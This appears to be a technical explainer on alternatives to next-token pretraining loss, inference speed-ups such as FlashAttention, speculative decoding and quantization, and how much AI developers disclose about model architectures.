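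OpenAI has never disclosed a pretraining loss for GPT-4 other than next-token prediction. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a model "pre-trained to predict the next token in a document" and withholds the training method. *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions after the release of GPT-4* later noted that the report contained too little information to check every prediction. The report's short description is also consistent with several of the changes below, which keep next-token prediction but rearrange the text or add a second term to the loss.

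### UL2 and the claim of halved compute

For a text of T tokens, the ordinary pretraining loss is

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

*UL2* (2022) replaces this single task with several kinds of repair. The model gets an incomplete text and has to produce the missing part:

| Task | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | The dog (blank) the porch because it was tired | slept on |
| Extreme | The dog slept (blank) was tired | on the porch because it |
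| Sequential | The dog slept on the | porch because it was tired |

The loss has the same form but covers only the target. Regular blanks average three tokens and remove about 15% of the text. Extreme blanks average 32 tokens or remove up to half of it. A marker at the start identifies the kind of task. The original mixture had seven variants in roughly equal shares, and some of the variants worked poorly alone.

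Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, applied the idea to PaLM, an already trained dense model from Google with 540 billion parameters. They trained it for another 20,000 steps on text from its original dataset. Half the examples were sequential, a quarter regular and a quarter extreme. They also removed the mask on later tokens within each input, so the model could read the input in both directions. The extra training covered 1.3 billion tokens, compared with 780 billion in the original run, and added 0.16% to the compute. They called the result U-PaLM.

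The claim that this halved the compute comes from giving the extra steps to three copies of PaLM saved during its original training. One resulting version of U-PaLM used about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations in total and matched the finished PaLM's average score on 26 language tasks. PaLM had used 2.5 × 10²⁴, about 2.3 times as many. A developer would still have to run the first part of the original training, but the small addition would replace the rest. Tay and colleagues put the saving at 4.4 million chip-hours. The extra training took roughly 61,000 chip-hours, with 512 chips running for about five days.

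The method raised scores on 21 of the 26 tasks when applied to the finished PaLM. Results varied more on a separate set of harder tasks, where accuracy rose from 69.1% to 86.1% on detecting sarcasm and from 55.3% to 67.0% on following directions, but fell from 92.3% to 86.5% on ordering events logically.

The saving may not be as large today. PaLM was trained on only 1.4 tokens per parameter, far below the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, so it had a lot left to learn. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM was trained on nearly 100, and the benefit shrank as its progress leveled off. Current small models are trained on far more text than that. Part of the gain may also come from the learning rate, which the extra run lowered from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶. Lowering it near the end of training usually improves a model whatever the loss. The factor of two comes from comparing U-PaLM with the original PaLM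 run, so it doesn't separate the effect of the lower learning rate from that of the new tasks.

Google used the idea again in PaLM 2 (2023). The PaLM 2 report describes a tuned mixture of pretraining objectives and credits UL2, but doesn't give the proportions. According to *Birdie* (2024), a later version of UL2 for decoder-only models added plain next-token prediction and used fewer kinds of blanks. The Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 reports describe pretraining in detail, and none of these models was trained with the UL2 mixture.

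### Fill-in-the-middle

Programmers often want a model to insert code between existing lines. Fill-in-the-middle trains this ability by reordering documents. It cuts a document at two random points and moves the middle to the end. "The dog slept on the porch" might become

(start) The dog (end) the porch (middle) slept on

where the words in brackets stand for special markers. The model then trains on the new sequence with the ordinary loss. To use it, a code editor puts the text before and after the cursor in the first two places, and the model continues after the third marker.

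In 2022, OpenAI researchers trained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to fill gaps in text. Rearranging half the training documents taught the models to do this without making their ordinary left-to-right predictions measurably worse, though it didn't save training compute. DeepSeek used the method on 10% of V3's pretraining data.

OpenAI may have used it for GPT-4 as well. The 2022 paper appeared on July 28, and the timeline in Thompson's *GPT-4* (2023) shows that GPT-4 finished training in August. Docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.5.1*, an independent version of OpenAI's tokenizer, shows that GPT-4's vocabulary also reserves the three markers. But GPT-3.5 Turbo and OpenAI's embedding models share that vocabulary, and a copy of the original code on Glama has the same markers in a separate encoding for editing. OpenAI could have reserved them for any of these models.

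### Learning from a stronger model's probabilities

A text shows only which token came next. In distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) also supplies its probability for each alternative, and the smaller model (the student) learns to match them:

L = −(1/T) Σ_t Σ_v q_t(v) log p_t(v)

Here q_t(v) is the teacher's probability for token v at position t, and p_t(v) is the student's. If q_t(v) is 1 for the actual next token and 0 for every other token, this is the ordinary next-token loss.

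Suppose three tokens are possible, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 while the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If the text continues with the first token, the ordinary loss pushes the student's scores by +0.6, −0.4 and −0.2 (times the learning rate). In another document with the same opening, the second token may come next, and the pushes are then −0.4, +0.6 and −0.2. Distillation pushes by +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1 in both cases. If the teacher's probabilities are right, this is the average of the ordinary pushes, so the student learns the same thing with less noise.

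Google measured the effect while developing Gemma 2 in 2024. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks with the ordinary loss and 67.7 with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. Both runs used the same amount of text, but the one with the teacher needed more compute. By the usual rule, training the student takes 12 billion operations per token and running the teacher takes another 14 billion, so the teacher more than doubles the compute unless the developer stores its probabilities and reuses them.

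The compute needed to train the teacher matters even more. Apple researchers found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) that distillation beat ordinary training if a teacher already existed or would serve several students, but only up to a compute budget that grew with the student's size. If the developer had to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training was generally better. This favors large developers, which already have strong models and release families of smaller ones.

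Outsiders can rarely use this loss with a closed model, because its service doesn't return the full set of probabilities. They can train on the model's written answers instead, but that is ordinary next-token prediction on different data.

### A penalty that keeps training stable

The z-loss is meant to keep the model's scores for the possible tokens from all drifting upward together, not to improve its predictions. The ordinary loss doesn't prevent this drift because it depends only on the differences between the scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, give the same probabilities as scores of 102, 101 and 100.

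The drift causes trouble because chips store numbers with limited precision. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighboring numbers are about 0.016 apart near 2 and 0.5 apart near 100. Rounding a token's score by 0.5 changes that token's probability relative to another's by a factor of about 1.65.

The remedy adds a small term to the loss:

L_z = 10⁻⁴ (log Z)², with Z = Σ exp(z_v)

where z_v is the score for token v and Z is the sum that softmax divides by. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, log Z is 2.41 and the penalty is 0.0006. For 102, 101 and 100, log Z is 102.41 and the penalty is 1.05, which is large compared with a typical pretraining loss of about 2. The model can avoid nearly all of it by lowering every score equally, without changing any prediction.

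Google used this term for PaLM, and the Allen Institute for AI used it for OLMo 2, an open model. It helps mostly by preventing failed runs, a benefit that a compute-equivalent gain from two successful runs doesn't measure. The load-balancing penalties in mixture-of-experts models also prevent problems during training.

### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction asks the model at each position for the next n tokens instead of one:

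L = −(1/T) Σ_t Σ_k log p_k(x_(t+k) | x_1, …, x_t), for k from 1 to n

In the simplest form, the model has n output heads that work independently, which makes later tokens hard to predict. Suppose "She moved to" is followed by "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability. The first head correctly assigns a probability of one half each to "New" and "Los", and the second does the same for "York" and "Angeles". Sampling from each head separately then produces "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time.

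Meta researchers tested independent heads in 2024. A 13-billion-parameter model with these heads solved 12% more problems on the programming test HumanEval than an ordinary model of the same size, but the smallest models did worse with them.

DeepSeek-V3 makes the predictions in sequence. The main model produces a vector h_t at position t and predicts token t+1 as usual. An extra layer then combines h_t with the embedding e of the actual token t+1 and predicts token t+2:

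h′_t = Layer(M [Norm(h_t); Norm(e_(t+1))])

The semicolon means joining the two vectors end to end, and the matrix M maps the result back to the normal width. In the example, the extra layer receives the first word, "New", as input when it predicts "York". The total loss is the ordinary loss plus λ times the loss for the second token. DeepSeek set λ to 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens and 0.1 for the rest.

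DeepSeek tested the method on two smaller mixture-of-experts models, with 15.7 and 228.7 billion parameters. It removed the extra layer before testing, so the models being compared cost the same to run:

| Test | 15.7B, ordinary | 15.7B, with second token | 228.7B, ordinary | 228.7B, with second token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on varied text, bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.658 | 0.657 |
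| MMLU (knowledge) | 50.0 | 53.3 | 67.5 | 66.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 25.4 | 31.4 | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 20.7 | 26.8 | 44.5 | 53.7 |

The next-token loss hardly changed, so a compute-equivalent gain based on loss would be close to 1. Most benchmark scores rose, but unevenly. The biggest gain, 9.2 points on HumanEval, amounts to 15 of its 164 problems. On MBPP, another programming test, the larger model improved by only 0.6 points.

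Later results are also mixed. In 2025, Zuhri and colleagues compared next-token and multi-token training at 340 million, 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters and found that multi-token training did not consistently improve results on standard language tests. They concluded that predicting the exact later tokens is too hard to be a useful extra task. Training the model to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear worked better overall.

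The clearer benefit is speed. If the developer keeps the extra layer, that layer can draft a token for the main model to check. DeepSeek found that the main model accepted 85% to 90% of the drafted tokens, which made generation about 1.8 times as fast. Developers have a reason to include the extra loss even if it doesn't improve the main model's answers.

### Diffusion language models

Diffusion models give up the left-to-right order. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Speed Always Wins*, describe them as an emerging way to generate text efficiently. In the common masked version, training picks a random fraction t between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability t and asks the model to recover all the hidden tokens at once:

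L = −E[(1/t) Σ log p(x_i | visible tokens)]

The sum covers the hidden tokens, and E is the average over random choices of t and of which tokens to hide. At t = 0.5, "The dog slept on the porch" might become "The (blank) slept (blank) (blank) porch". The factor 1/t makes up for having fewer hidden tokens when t is low. With this weighting, the loss is an upper bound on the negative log probability of the whole text.

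To write an answer, the model starts with all blanks, fills in the tokens it predicts with the highest probability, and repeats until no blanks remain. Because it fills several blanks at once, it can choose tokens that don't belong together, as in "New Angeles". Filling fewer blanks per step reduces this risk but takes longer.

The task is close to filling in UL2's extreme blanks. *Leveraging Pretrained Language Models as Energy Functions for Glauber Dynamics Text Diffusion* (2026) builds a diffusion model on pretrained UL2 models, which can already fill gaps and continue text.

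A diffusion model can be faster than an ordinary model when serving a single request, but it is slower in large batches. To write a 256-token answer, an ordinary model reads its weights 256 times and processes 256 tokens. A diffusion model that writes the same answer in 32 steps reads its weights only 32 times, but it processes all 256 positions at every step, or 8,192 in total. It can therefore be up to eight times as fast for a single request, where reading memory is the limit. In a large batch, where arithmetic is the limit, it is slower because it has to process 32 times as many positions. It also can't use an ordinary KV cache, because every newly filled token can change the keys and values of the others. Many newer designs therefore write the text in blocks from left to right and use diffusion only within each block, so they can cache the keys and values of finished blocks.

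Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion, from May 2025, generated 1,479 tokens a second. It nearly matched the company's small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on the coding test HumanEval, with 89.6% against 90.2%, but was far behind on the science test GPQA Diamond, with 40.4% against 56.5%. LLaDA, an open-weight diffusion model with 8 billion parameters from the same year, scored 65.9 on MMLU, against 65.4 for Meta's LLaMA 3 of the same size. This shows that diffusion can produce a competent model of that size, but it is little evidence of which loss is more efficient, because the two models had different training data.

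Diffusion may have an advantage when text is scarce, because each pass over a document hides different tokens for the model to predict. Prabhudesai and colleagues found in 2025 that repeated text was almost as useful as new text for about four passes with ordinary models and about 100 with diffusion models. The diffusion models needed more compute to gain this benefit, so the method would suit a developer with plenty of compute but little text.

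Developers can also convert an existing next-token model into a diffusion model instead of training one from scratch. LLaDA2.0, released in late 2025, did this with models of up to 100 billion parameters. A diffusion model made this way may get most of its knowledge from next-token prediction.

### Why next-token prediction has remained the base

In next-token prediction, almost every token the model processes provides a training signal. UL2's regular denoising task hides only about 15% of the text for the model to predict, and U-PaLM reserved half of each 2,048-token sequence for inputs that didn't count toward the loss. The model may learn more from each target in these harder tasks, but that gain has to make up for having fewer targets.

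Next-token prediction also suits chat, because each new message goes at the end and the server can reuse its cache of the earlier ones. If the model attended to the whole conversation in both directions, as U-PaLM does with its inputs, the server would have to recompute the cache after every message.

Developers also rely on next-token loss for planning, because they can compare it between runs and extrapolate it from small models to large ones. OpenAI, for example, tracked GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code. Tay and colleagues had to compare benchmark scores instead, because losses on UL2's tasks aren't comparable with losses on ordinary text. A new objective has to be good enough to justify giving up next-token loss as a measure or maintaining a second one.

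Many of the useful alternatives to plain next-token prediction still include it. Fill-in-the-middle rearranges the text within some documents, and the z-loss and multi-token prediction add terms to the ordinary loss. A developer who uses all three can still accurately say the model learned to predict the next token.

### What a loss leaves behind in the weights

An open-weight release has to include the architecture, or the model wouldn't run. The sizes of the matrices show how many experts a layer has and how many numbers it caches per token. The training loss isn't needed after training, and the released files may contain little or no trace of it.

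| Loss | Main purpose | Possible trace in an open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| UL2 mixture | Better predictions | Markers for the type of task |
| Fill-in-the-middle | Inserting text | Three markers in the vocabulary |
| Distillation | A better small model | No specific trace |
| z-loss | Stable training | Values of log Z close to zero |
| Multi-token prediction | Faster generation, sometimes better answers | An extra layer, unless the developer removes it |
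| Diffusion | Faster generation | Code that fills blanks in parallel |

Researchers with the weights can follow up on some of these traces by checking whether the markers' embeddings look trained, testing whether the model fills gaps when the markers appear in its input, or measuring log Z on ordinary text. The results can suggest that a developer used a certain loss, but they don't show its weight in the total loss, the share of data it covered or how much it helped. A short training phase with a new loss is especially easy to miss. For example, U-PaLM added no matrices to PaLM, and its new tasks made up less than 0.2% of its training.

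Outsiders see only a closed model's answers, its speed and sometimes its tokenizer. A model that fills gaps in text well may have trained on rearranged documents, or it may have learned the skill from instructions in post-training. Fast generation could come from an extra prediction head or from a separate small model that drafts tokens.

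## Inference methods that make a trained model faster

Developers can make a trained model faster and cheaper by improving the software that runs it. Each method relieves a particular bottleneck, such as slow memory, wasted memory or idle arithmetic units. Most leave the model's predictions unchanged.

### FlashAttention

A GPU, the kind of chip that runs most language models, has a large main memory and a small, much faster memory next to its arithmetic units. On Nvidia's A100, from 2020, the main memory delivers up to 2 terabytes a second, while the on-chip memory delivers about 19 but holds only about 20 megabytes. A straightforward implementation of attention writes the whole table of scores to main memory, reads it back for the softmax, writes the resulting weights, and reads those back to average the values. For 8,192 tokens, one head's table takes 134 megabytes at 16 bits per score.

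Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, avoided these trips by tiling. Their method cuts the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit on the chip, computes the scores for one pair of blocks at a time, and never stores the full table. The difficulty is that softmax divides by a sum over all the scores, which isn't known until the last block. The method therefore keeps a running softmax. For each query it tracks the highest score so far, m, the sum of exponentials ℓ and an unfinished output O. When a block with scores s_j and values v_j arrives, it updates them:

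m_new = max(m, highest s_j)

ℓ_new = e^(m − m_new) ℓ + Σ e^(s_j − m_new)

O_new = e^(m − m_new) O + Σ e^(s_j − m_new) v_j

After the last block, O/ℓ is the ordinary attention output. Suppose the first block has scores of 1 and 0, and the second has a single score of 2. After the first block, m is 1 and ℓ is 1 + 0.37 = 1.37. The second block raises m to 2, so the old sum shrinks to 0.50 and ℓ becomes 1.50. The last token's weight is 1/1.50 = 0.67, the same as when softmax is applied to all three scores at once.

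Dao and colleagues timed attention in a GPT-2 model on an A100, with 1,024 tokens per text and a batch of 64. For a forward and backward pass, FlashAttention cut traffic to main memory from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. The arithmetic increased by 13% because the backward pass recomputes the attention scores instead of reading them from memory. At inference, FlashAttention helps most in prefill. In decoding, each request has only one new query, and most of the traffic comes from reading the KV cache, which tiling can't avoid.

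On newer chips, exponentials have become a bottleneck in attention. Nvidia's B200 multiplies matrices about twice as fast as its predecessor, the H100, but computes exponentials no faster. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) calculated in *FlashAttention-4* that for a block of 128 queries and 128 keys, the exponentials now take as long as the matrix multiplications, 1,024 clock cycles each. Their version runs the two at the same time and computes 10% to 25% of the exponentials with a polynomial on other arithmetic units. It also rescales ℓ and O only when they would change by a factor of more than 256. It reached 71% of the B200's peak speed and was up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's own library. Nvidia has since adopted many of the same techniques, and its library has caught up.

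### Paged caches, continuous batching and shared prompts

Early serving systems reserved one continuous block of memory for each request's KV cache, large enough for the longest answer allowed. If a request had a limit of 2,048 tokens but stopped after 300, 85% of its block went unused. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that only 20% to 38% of the cache memory in such systems held data for actual tokens.

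vLLM manages the key-value cache the way operating systems manage memory. It divides the cache into small blocks, allocates them as the text grows and records their locations in a table. With blocks of 16 tokens, each request wastes space for at most 15 tokens, so more requests fit into the same memory. vLLM served 2 to 4 times as many requests as earlier systems at the same latency.

Continuous batching keeps the slots in a batch occupied by removing finished requests after every step and admitting waiting ones. Without it, a batch runs until its longest answer is complete, so a request that finishes after 100 tokens leaves its slot idle for 900 steps if another request generates 1,000.

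Paging also lets requests share memory. If thousands of requests begin with the same instructions, the system can process them once and point every request's table to the same blocks. The instructions must match exactly, because a token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it.

### Separate machines for prefill and decoding

When a long prompt reaches a GPU that is generating answers for other users, their next tokens have to wait. *DistServe* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by processing prompts (prefill) and generating answers (decoding) on separate GPUs. The prefill GPU sends the finished KV cache to the decoding GPU. In tests of a 13-billion-parameter model on A100s, with 512-token prompts and 64-token answers, one GPU doing both jobs could handle about 1.6 requests a second within the latency limits. A GPU doing only prefill could handle 5.6, and one doing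 only decoding could handle 10. Two prefill GPUs and one decoding GPU can therefore handle 10 requests a second, or 3.3 per GPU, about twice as many as a GPU doing both jobs.

The benefit of separating prompt processing from answer generation depends heavily on the traffic. Mitra, Borkar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Buzz*, simulated hundreds of thousands of configurations of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Separation helped most with long prompts, short answers and models above 10 billion parameters. In another simulation, *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026), separation was better for seven of eight models when prompts were much longer than answers. When prompts and answers were equally long, keeping the phases together was better for every model tested.

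The split of GPUs between the two groups also has to suit the workload. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (Pandey, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that the slower group limits the throughput of the whole system, so adding GPUs to the faster group doesn't increase it.

Running prefill and decoding on the same machines can leave GPUs idle in large mixture-of-experts models, because the GPUs have to wait for one another. *Prorsa* (2026) reports that GPUs running DeepSeek-V3.2 this way were idle 36% to 60% of the time, because a prefill on one GPU could stall decoding on all the others. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) found that prefill for a new prompt slowed decoding by about 48% at a batch size of 200, while prefill for a follow-up message in a cached conversation slowed it by about 2%. A decoding machine can therefore also run the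 prefill for later turns.

### Speculative decoding

Because decoding for a few requests leaves arithmetic units idle, running five tokens through the model takes hardly longer than running one, but the model can process them together only if it already knows what they are. Speculative decoding guesses them. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, describe these steps:

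1. A cheap draft model writes γ tokens one after another. The system records the draft model's probabilities, q, at each position.
2. The large model processes all the drafted tokens in parallel and produces its own probabilities, p, for each of those positions and for the next one.
3. The system goes through the draft from left to right and accepts each token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). At the first rejection, it discards that token and the rest of the draft.
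4. It replaces the rejected token with one drawn from max(0, p − q), rescaled to add up to 1. If it accepted the whole draft, it draws one more token from p.

The acceptance rule makes the output follow the large model's probabilities exactly, however bad the draft is. Suppose the draft model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the large model gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The system always accepts the first token when it is drafted, accepts the second two-thirds of the time and accepts the third half the time. Accepted drafts therefore produce the three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. In the remaining 20% of cases, the system replaces the rejected token with the first token, because it is the only one with a lower probability in the draft model than in the large model. This raises the first token's total to 0.7, so all three probabilities match the large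 model's.

The acceptance rate α in this example is 0.8. If every drafted token has the same independent chance α of acceptance, the expected number of tokens per check is

1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

because the first token is certain, the second requires one accepted draft, the third requires two, and so on. With α = 0.8 and γ = 4, this gives about 3.4 tokens per check.

The actual speedup is smaller because drafting takes time. If one step of the draft model takes a fraction c of the large model's time, the speedup is the number above divided by 1 + γc. Leviathan and colleagues used draft models with c below 0.05, which would give a speedup of at least 2.8 in the example. *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured a c of about 0.125 for a 1-billion-parameter draft model with Llama 3-70B, and estimated 0.375 for a 0.6-billion-parameter draft model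 with Qwen3-8B. At those values, the formula gives speedups of 2.2 and 1.3.

Checking isn't free either. The large model processes five positions to produce 3.4 tokens on average, which is about 1.5 times the usual arithmetic. In a small batch the extra work uses idle units, but in a large batch it takes capacity from other requests. Liu and colleagues measured the effect in vLLM on H100s, using a trained add-on called EAGLE to draft three tokens at a time:

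| Model | GPUs | Task | Speedup at batch size 1 | Speedup in larger batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1 | School mathematics | 1.73× | 1.21× at 128 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1 | Chat | 1.68× | 1.61× at 32 |
| Llama 3-70B | 4 | Chat | 1.96× | 1.72× at 32 |

The drop can be steeper. With a newer version of EAGLE, *AgentSpec* (2026) reports a speedup of more than 2.5× for Qwen3-8B on programming tasks at batch size 1, but a slowdown when the maximum batch size exceeded 32. In Meta's production system, the speedup fell with batch size for Llama 4 Maverick but rose for Llama 3.1 8B, according to *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025).

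*SPEED-Bench* (2026) notes that mixture-of-experts models can benefit at larger batch sizes, because each expert receives few tokens and arithmetic rarely limits speed. For a single request, they may benefit less than dense models. If five tokens chose their experts at random, Kimi K3 would have to read about 77 routed experts per layer, instead of the 16 it reads for one token.

Instead of using a separate draft model, a system can take the draft from the extra layer used in multi-token prediction or copy phrases from earlier in the text. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, copying usually worked worse, but it beat EAGLE on code editing with the two 8-billion-parameter models because edited code repeats much of the original.

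### Quantization

Quantization stores numbers in fewer bits. In the common integer version, a group of weights shares a scale s, and the system stores each weight w as a small whole number:

q = round(w / s), with w ≈ q × s

Four bits can represent the whole numbers from −7 to 7, with one value to spare. If the largest weight in a group is 0.7, the scale is 0.1, and a weight of 0.34 is stored as 3, which stands for 0.3. The error is 0.04 and can't exceed 0.05. With 8 bits the steps are 18 times finer. A single outlier can make the rest of its group inaccurate, because a weight of 7 would raise the scale to 1 and round 0.34 to 0. Small groups limit this damage but require storing more scales. Some methods also rotate the weights first to spread outliers over many entries, then cancel the rotation elsewhere in the model.

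Nvidia's NVFP4 format stores 4-bit floating-point numbers in groups of 16, with a shared scale for each group. *Full-duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion* (2026) reports a typical error of 9.5% after converting a speech model's experts to this format. The whole model shrank by a factor of 3.2 instead of 4 because the scales take up space and other parts of the model stayed at 8 bits or more.

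Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Decoding Meets Quantization*, tested what such errors do to Llama 3 models. Activations are the intermediate vectors that the weights multiply, and the scores are percentages of problems solved:

| Precision | 8B, mathematics (GSM8K) | 8B, programming (HumanEval) | 70B, mathematics | 70B, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 77.0 | 61.6 | 91.1 | 78.7 |
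| 8-bit weights and activations | 77.3 | 58.5 | 90.6 | 74.4 |
| 4-bit weights | 73.2 | 53.0 | 89.3 | 75.0 |
| 4-bit weights, rotated first | 73.7 | 57.9 | 90.2 | 76.2 |

Zhang and colleagues call the 8-bit version and the versions with 4-bit weights nearly lossless. That seems generous for the smaller model on programming, where it solved 14 fewer of the 164 problems after plain 4-bit rounding. The larger model's performance dropped less at 4 bits.

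Storing only the weights in 4 bits speeds up decoding, which is limited by how fast the GPU can read memory, but does little for prefill. Speeding up prefill requires low-precision arithmetic, with activations also in 8 or 4 bits. *AutoEMatic* (2026) describes a system that chooses the precision while the model runs. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and MiniMax-M2.7 on four Nvidia GB300 GPUs, the system decoded 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast as full precision at batch sizes from 1 to 128. It decoded 90% to 98% as fast as NVFP4.

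Quantizing the key-value cache leaves memory for more requests and reduces the data read in long contexts, but it may not immediately speed up inference. *Memory-Efficient Speculative Decoding with Quantized Draft KV Cache* (2026) shrank a draft model's cache by about two-thirds by storing keys and values in 4 bits. The prototype was still slower than the 16-bit version because it lacked optimized code.

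Developers can also prepare a model for low precision during training. The forward pass rounds the weights the same way inference will, while the backward pass ignores the rounding so that gradients can still adjust the full-precision copies. Training then favors weights that work well after rounding. Training can also become faster if the chip does the arithmetic in low precision. *FLAMIA* (2026) provides 4-bit and 8-bit attention code for training on the B200 and B300.

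### Which methods change the outputs

FlashAttention, paging, continuous batching, prompt reuse and the use of separate machines all perform the same calculation in a different order or place. Speculative decoding can produce a different answer on a particular run, but every answer keeps the same probability. Quantization changes the model's probabilities. When it is combined with speculative decoding, the outputs exactly follow the distribution of the model that checks the drafts. *Quasar* (2026), for example, checks drafts with an 8-bit model, so its outputs follow the 8-bit model's distribution.

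In practice even the exact methods can change the text, because chips round intermediate results and the order of operations affects the rounding. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the answers then diverge. When Liu and colleagues ran Llama 3.1-8B without speculative decoding, always choosing the most likely token, its answers to the same prompts averaged 737 tokens at batch size 1 and 674 at batch size 32. Speculative decoding caused differences of similar size, in no consistent direction.

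### Why the gains don't multiply

Several of these methods use the same idle arithmetic units. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit arithmetic, reading the weights takes a quarter of the time, so the balance point on the TPU v5e falls from about 240 tokens per step to 60. If speculative decoding checks five positions per request, 12 requests reach it. Beyond that point, drafting more tokens adds time to each step.

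Zhang and colleagues observed this conflict with EAGLE-2 on an A100. For the 8-billion-parameter model, checking a draft of 60 tokens took less than 1.2 times as long as an ordinary step at 16 bits, but 1.8 times as long with 4-bit weights. Shorter drafts therefore worked better for the quantized model. The team then added a small model that filtered the drafts before the large one checked them. For Llama 3-70B with 4-bit weights, this raised the speedup to 2.78×, 1.31 times that of EAGLE-2 alone.

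Other combinations run into similar limits. Paging makes room for larger batches, but speculative decoding helps less in those batches. When prefill and decoding run on separate machines, faster decoding doesn't increase throughput once prefill is the slower phase. Some methods do combine well. *BitNest* (2026) describes storing each weight as a 4-bit number plus a 4-bit correction. The system drafts with the first part alone and checks with both, so the draft model needs no extra memory for weights.

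### The ceiling on fixed hardware

For a given model and chip, each of these methods has a limit. FlashAttention-4 reaches 71% of the B200's peak speed in its best case, so perfect code could be at most 1.4 times as fast in that case. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) improved on FlashAttention-4 by 7.3% on average. In one profile of the improved code, removing all the remaining idle time would have increased speed by only about 3.7% at the same clock speed. A paged cache with almost no waste can't save much more memory through better packing. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit weights cuts the amount of weight data read by a factor of four, and even 1-bit weights would cut it by only another factor of four.

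Decoding speed for a single user has a limit too, set by the time it takes to read the active parameters. *RoofLang* (2026) uses this bound to explain the fastest configurations in its simulations. Speculative decoding can exceed this bound. With an acceptance rate of α = 0.8, however, it yields fewer than 1/(1 − α) = 5 tokens per check no matter how long the draft is, so raising that limit requires a better draft.

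*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 blog post, guesses that such optimizations might gain 20× over a careless early implementation on the same hardware, and perhaps 3× once the easy improvements are done. Its author wrote it quickly and has no experience training language models, so the numbers are rough, but the argument that these gains have a ceiling doesn't depend on them. New chips keep creating more optimization work. For example, the B300 computes exponentials twice as fast as the B200, which removes much of the reason for FlashAttention-4's polynomial.

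### What users notice

A provider can adopt any of these methods without changing how customers send requests or receive answers. Users can't detect the exact methods from the text, since answers already vary with batch size. Quantization can lower accuracy, but a drop of one or two percentage points is hard to notice without hundreds of test questions. Users may see faster answers or a lower price, or they may see no change if the provider uses the savings to serve more customers or increase its profit.

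## What developers disclose and what outsiders can recover

Customers can't tell from a model's answers how it is built, so most of what outsiders know about architectures comes from developers' own documents. For the strongest closed models, those documents contain far less architectural detail than they did in 2020.

### From the GPT-3 paper to system cards

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed the layers, width, attention heads, batch size and learning rate of eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. It also listed the training data by source and share. Readers could check the reported compute with the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per training token. For 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, that gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations, and OpenAI reported 3.14 × 10²³. OpenAI wrote that GPT-3 alternated full attention with a local pattern but didn't give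 the width of that pattern, and it never identified the two book collections in the data.

The GPT-4 report of March 2023 had none of these tables. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for omitting details about "architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction, training method, or similar", in a sentence quoted in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI did show how well it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller runs, but it set GPT-4's compute to 1 on the axis, so readers couldn't work out the real amount. Two months later, Google withheld the size and architecture of PaLM 2, although it had published both for PaLM the year before.

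Developers now describe closed models mainly in system cards, which are documents about safety. The "Model Data and Training" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers filtering the data, partly to reduce personal information, and using reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason before answering. It doesn't give the model's size, architecture, pretraining loss or compute. According to the table of contents, the section takes up about one page of more than 70. The cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 open the same section with almost the same words.

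System cards say a lot about model behavior and occasionally disclose how products relate to each other. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two are one model with different safeguards, so counting product names would overstate the number of models.

OpenAI published much more about gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. The larger model has 116.8 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token. It has 36 layers, each with 128 experts, and runs four of them per token. The layers alternate between full attention and attention over a window of 128 tokens, and 64 query heads share eight sets of keys and values. Each head has a learned number in the denominator of its softmax, which lets it give little weight to every token when none are relevant.

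OpenAI was less specific about how it trained gpt-oss. It said the data was "trillions of tokens" with a focus on science, programming and general knowledge, and that training took 2.1 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. The release is weak evidence about OpenAI's closed models, because most of the design was already familiar from other open-weight models and OpenAI could have left out anything it wanted to keep private.

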